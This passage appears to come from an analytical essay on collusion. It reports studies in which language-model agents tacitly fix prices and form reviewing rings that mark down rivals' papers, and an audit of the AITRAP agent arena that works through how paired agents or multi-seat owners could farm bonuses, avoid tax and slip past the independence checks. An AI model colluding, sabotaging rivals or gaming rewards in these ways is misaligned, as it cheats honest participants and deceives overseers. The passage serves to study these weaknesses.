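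Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, had language-model agents set prices in a simulated market and varied the number of sellers. Prices were 22% above the competitive level with two sellers and 36% with three, but only 11% with four and 3% with five. Citation trading may not weaken in the same way as a community grows, because two scholars can cite each other whatever the others do, whereas one seller's low price can make it hard for all the others to keep prices high.

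Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Reviews Gate Access*, come closer to a scholarly community by simulating conferences whose members review one another's papers. If a paper gets R reviewers at random from the A − 1 other members, and its author has m allies, the chance that an ally reviews it is at most

E = R × m/(A − 1).

With four reviewers, 19 allies and 10,000 members, E is below 1%. In the simulation, a ring of 20 got 0.243% of its papers accepted through collusion. When reviewers could request particular papers and organisers granted 30% of the allies' requests, the share rose to 71.0%.

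Assigning papers to reviewers at random can protect reviews in a large community, because reviewers may not get the papers they request. It cannot protect citation counts, because scholars choose their own references. Random assignment also disadvantages honest authors, whose papers may go to reviewers who know less about the subject.

The two-agent game also has no outsiders for a ring to harm. Li and colleagues put 50 language-model agents in a simulated conference, with two rings of five. Ring members run by DeepSeek marked down a rival's paper in 75% of the cases where they could, compared with 12% for other reviewers. The rate was still 39% when they were told to count only their own acceptances. The gap was smaller with Qwen but in the same direction. Scholars in a citation ring could do similar harm by not citing a rival's relevant work, and a citation count would not record the omission.

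## AITRAP: an agent arena that combines several safeguards

AITRAP is a public website where AI agents extend one another's reasoning and earn credits for it. Lei and Lei (2026), in *Incentive Pathologies in a Live LLM Agent Arena*, audited it from 16 to 25 October 2026. At the time, it had 22 seats (accounts, each for an agent with its own language model) and about 96,000 nodes. A node is a step of reasoning that an agent attaches to an earlier node, its parent. Most new nodes "deepen" the parent's line of reasoning, and others branch off from it.

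Extending a node is much like citing a paper, because it adds one to the older node's count of continuations. But AITRAP gives credits to the agent that adds the new node, as if a journal paid authors for every reference they included. A high continuation count may therefore mean only that the node was a convenient place to earn credits.

### How agents earn credits

Every new node earns a seed reward, which was 100 credits for the deepening nodes in the audit. A progressive tax then takes a larger share from agents that earn more. Lei and Lei (2026) add in *How a Prediction Dies* that the platform refunds the tax on a node to the first node that extends it.

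Under a progressive tax, an owner who splits the same earnings across several seats pays less. Suppose the rate were 10% on the first 1,000 credits and 50% above that. One seat that earned 2,000 credits would pay 600, while two seats that earned 1,000 each would pay 200 in total. *PASS Is a Claim, Not an Observation* (Lei and Lei, 2026) reports that some people run several accounts on AITRAP, so splitting is possible there.

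The platform also calculates a deferred reward:

deferred reward = u × τ × δ.

Here u is 1 for the first continuation by another agent and 0 for later ones, and τ depends on the type of step. The last factor, δ, equals the depth for depths 1 to 3 and is 5 from depth 4 onwards. In the audit's examples, the deferred reward is 5 credits, less than 2% of the largest total. The platform recorded these credits during the audit but did not pay them, so AITRAP provides no evidence on whether delaying rewards works. The best evidence on that still comes from executives' shares.

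"Depth" on AITRAP is only a node's position in a chain of steps, so rewarding it is not depth weighting. An agent can reach depth 4 by adding one trivial step after another, even if nobody else uses those steps.

### The 180-credit bonus

An agent that extends a deep node can earn a bonus of 180 credits. Lei and Lei reconstructed the rule from the platform's code and found four conditions, all of which must hold:

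1. The agent has not extended this node before.
2. Nobody else has extended it before, including its creator.
3. The node is itself a deepening step, is at depth 4 or more, and belongs to another agent.
4. The node was its creator's first deepening step under its own parent.

The fourth condition presumably stops an agent from attaching many parallel steps to one node so that a partner can collect a bonus on each. The table shows the credits the platform recorded for four nodes.

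| Node | Depth | Who extended it first | Seed | Bonus | Deferred, unpaid | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| eae6725f | 6 | Another agent | 100 | 180 | 5 | 285 |
| 4f7c08fe | 9 | Another agent | 100 | 180 | 5 | 285 |
| 807ee7f2 | 7 | Its creator | 100 | 0 | 5 | 105 |
| 07249c50 | 8 | Its creator | 100 | 0 | 5 | 105 |

Suppose agent A writes a node at depth 7 and then adds a step to clarify it. A gets no bonus for the step, because the third condition rules out extending one's own node. Agent B later reads the node and adds a useful objection. A's clarification counts as an earlier continuation, so B fails the second condition and earns 100 credits instead of the 280 it would have earned if A had stopped after the first node. The record is public, so a self-interested B can check it and avoid any node whose author has already developed it.

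Lei and Lei would fix this by paying the bonus for the first continuation that comes from someone other than the creator. B would then get the 180 credits, and A would still get no bonus for extending its own node. They call this an observation, not a recommendation, because the platform's provider may have reasons for the current rule that outsiders cannot see. This caveat is odd because the first author, Lei Zhenbing, created the platform and deployed its rule changes.

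The repair would not stop two agents from working together. Suppose A and B take turns extending a chain already at depth 4. Each step is the first to extend its parent and comes from the other agent, so all four conditions hold every time. Ten steps would earn 2,800 credits before tax, while a single agent writing all ten would earn 1,000. The steps could be worthless, because none of the conditions concerns their content.

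If A and B belong to the same person, they can still collect the bonus, because the rule compares seats, not their owners. *Traxia* (Dogah, 2026) closes this gap by applying the self-citation discount to all agents registered to the same researcher.

A few nodes met all four conditions and still earned no bonus. Lei and Lei suspect an undocumented fifth condition, such as a daily budget, which would also limit what A and B could earn. Their description of the rule went through five versions in three days of public discussion. The first version, that depth alone triggers the bonus, failed when someone found a counterexample at depth 8. During this time, honest agents were working for a reward without knowing its terms.

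The platform announced that continuations at depth 4 or deeper would earn ten times the usual reward. Lei and Lei put the actual multiplier at 2.85 (285/100), or 2.8 without the unpaid credits. But their formula calculates the bonus from a seed reward of 20, as 20 × (10 − 1) = 180, which would bring the total to 200 credits, ten times the usual amount. An update on 21 October changed the seed rewards, so the two figures may belong to different periods. If so, the announcement may have been accurate for newer nodes.

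### Scores before and after the rule changes

AITRAP changed its rules twice during the audit. On 19 October it reformed the progressive tax, and on 21 October the V3.0 update changed the seed rewards and how agents choose their next action. Lei and Lei compared the seats by their node-activity scores, which appear to depend heavily on continuations. One node had about 5,960 continuations and a score nearly equal to that number.

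On 19 October, before the tax reform had taken full effect, the top four seats held 97.2% of the total score. By 25 October they held 49.4%, or 56.7% if some seats are treated as a single participant. The top ten held 92% to 93% in three snapshots after V3.0. The share held by the seats ranked fifth to tenth therefore rose from at most 2.8% to about 43%.

Nobody kept the top-ten figure for 19 October, but it was at least 97.2%, since the top four alone held that much. The top ten's share therefore also fell, by at least four percentage points, and the other twelve seats gained a little. Lei and Lei suggest that the top ten kept such a large share because the tax falls on agents that write new nodes, while the creator of a popular old node still receives the full gain from each continuation.

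These figures are not enough to conclude that the new rules spread activity more widely, because the two changes came two days apart, the second combined two interventions, and no comparable arena kept the old rules. AITRAP also grew from 19 agents and 46,957 nodes on 10 October to 22 agents and 95,948 nodes on 25 October, and new agents could have reduced the top four's share under any rules. An owner who moved work to extra seats to avoid the tax would also have lowered that share without giving up any credits.

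Recorded events per node had clearly begun to fall earlier. They dropped from 7.36 on 16 October to 7.07 on 25 October, and nearly half of that drop came before the end of 19 October. To separate the effects, Lei and Lei propose an experiment that varies the seed rule and the action rule independently while keeping the tax fixed.

### Many nodes or many continuations

The ranking of the agents depends heavily on what one counts. These are four of the seats on 25 October.

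| Agent | Activity score | Nodes written | Score per node |
|---|---|---|---|
| traeglm | 20,141 | 33,952 | 0.59 |
| agentglm | 18,907 | 2,928 | 6.46 |
| qwenwork | 7,782 | 8 | 972.75 |
| mulerun_sa_v3 | 178 | 3,533 | 0.05 |

The agent traeglm had written over a third of all the nodes in the arena, and 99% of its actions were deepening steps. A prize per node would give mulerun_sa_v3 about 440 times as much as qwenwork, but a prize based on activity scores would give qwenwork about 44 times as much as mulerun_sa_v3.

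The activity score is harder for an agent to raise alone because it depends on what other agents do, but it is still a proxy metric. Lei and Lei describe mulerun_sa_v3's output as low-quality, but they infer this from its low score per node. The eight nodes by qwenwork may be excellent, or they may be near the start of popular chains, where many agents looking for credits would find them.

### Claims with a stake

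AITRAP also has a form of deposit. An agent can register a claim about the arena with something at stake, and other agents can challenge it. In *How a Prediction Dies*, Lei and Lei follow one such claim about "bridges", nodes that link two of the arena's six problem areas. Five of the first nine bridges were attached to one family of nodes, and the claim was that this family would keep its majority.

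Three challenges from other agents forced the claimant to define its terms and set a test. In the first snapshot with at least 20 bridges, at least half had to belong to that family. On 25 October only 9 of 79 did, so the claimant refuted its own claim and gave up the stake. It had first tried its program on the nine early bridges and found a fault that would have given a result of 0 out of 79.

The procedure worked here, but under easy conditions. Anyone could check the claim by counting, and the person behind the claimant was Lei Zhenbing, who had good reason to be seen obeying his own platform's rules. Of the roughly 54 outcomes in the claims system during the audit, about 50 were batch withdrawals and only three were concessions by individual claimants. This is too little evidence to tell whether stakes deter other people from making careless claims.

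### How independent the audit was

Lei Zhenbing's role also affects how far readers can rely on the audit. It states that he operates none of the 22 seats. But Lei and Lei disclose in *PASS Is a Claim* that they operate three agent identities on the platform, and *How a Prediction Dies* names him as the human principal of the agent whose nodes other seats extended most often (13,476 times). These statements may be compatible if some identities fall outside the 22 seats, or if he supervises an agent without running it. The authors published most of the data, so other people can recheck much of the analysis. Several of the findings are also unflattering to the platform.

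One of those findings concerns azone_god, an account that Lei Zhenbing uses to announce repairs to the platform. Lei and Lei checked ten announced repairs and could not confirm four of them in the files named, but in all four cases matching code existed elsewhere or in a place that the check should have covered. The failures are evidence of inaccurate announcements and imperfect checking, but they don't establish that any repair was missing.

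In a stress test of AITRAP's system for handling challenges, one agent withdrew 50 nodes in a burst. Nobody noticed for at least six hours, and the discovery came from another agent's public post, not from the automatic monitoring. Two agents that took turns extending each other's nodes would be much harder to spot than 50 withdrawals at once. The platform's complete public record makes it possible to detect such patterns across rounds, but only if someone looks for them.

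### Ten endorsements or an outside citation

Lei and Lei end by proposing an untested way to decide which claims reviewers should examine first. A claim would get priority if at least ten independent seats endorsed it or if a paper outside the platform cited it within 90 days. The platform would judge independence by looking at which seats endorse each other.

Lei and Lei stress that neither channel would establish that a claim is true, because ten agents can all be wrong and a paper can cite a claim to criticize it. If each of ten agents has a 20% chance of endorsing a false claim and their errors are independent, the chance that all ten endorse it is about one in ten million. If a shared misconception misleads all ten in 5% of cases, the chance is at least one in twenty.

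*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that when two language models are both wrong, they often give the same answer, and that more accurate models do this more often. Two models from different companies, with no publicly known connection, agreed on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. Ten seats that run different models therefore don't provide ten independent checks, even if each seat has a different owner.

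The test for independence would also miss some collusion. An owner with eleven seats could use ten of them to endorse every claim from the eleventh and never use the eleventh to endorse anything in return, so no pair of seats would look reciprocal.

An outside citation could be even easier to arrange, because a claimant can post a paper that cites the claim. *How a Prediction Dies* might qualify, unless the platform excluded papers by people connected with the claimant. The paper discusses Lei Zhenbing's own claim and mainly finds that it was false.

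These weaknesses matter less for choosing what to review than they would for paying rewards, because a bad choice wastes only some reviewing time. Lei and Lei also decided not to treat a claim as refuted if nobody cites it within 180 days, since it may have gone unnoticed. Still, a correct claim from a little-known agent could wait a long time. On 25 October the platform listed six of the 22 seats as inactive. A claimant at one of the other 16 would need endorsements from ten of the remaining 15, or an outside author who happened to be writing about AITRAP.
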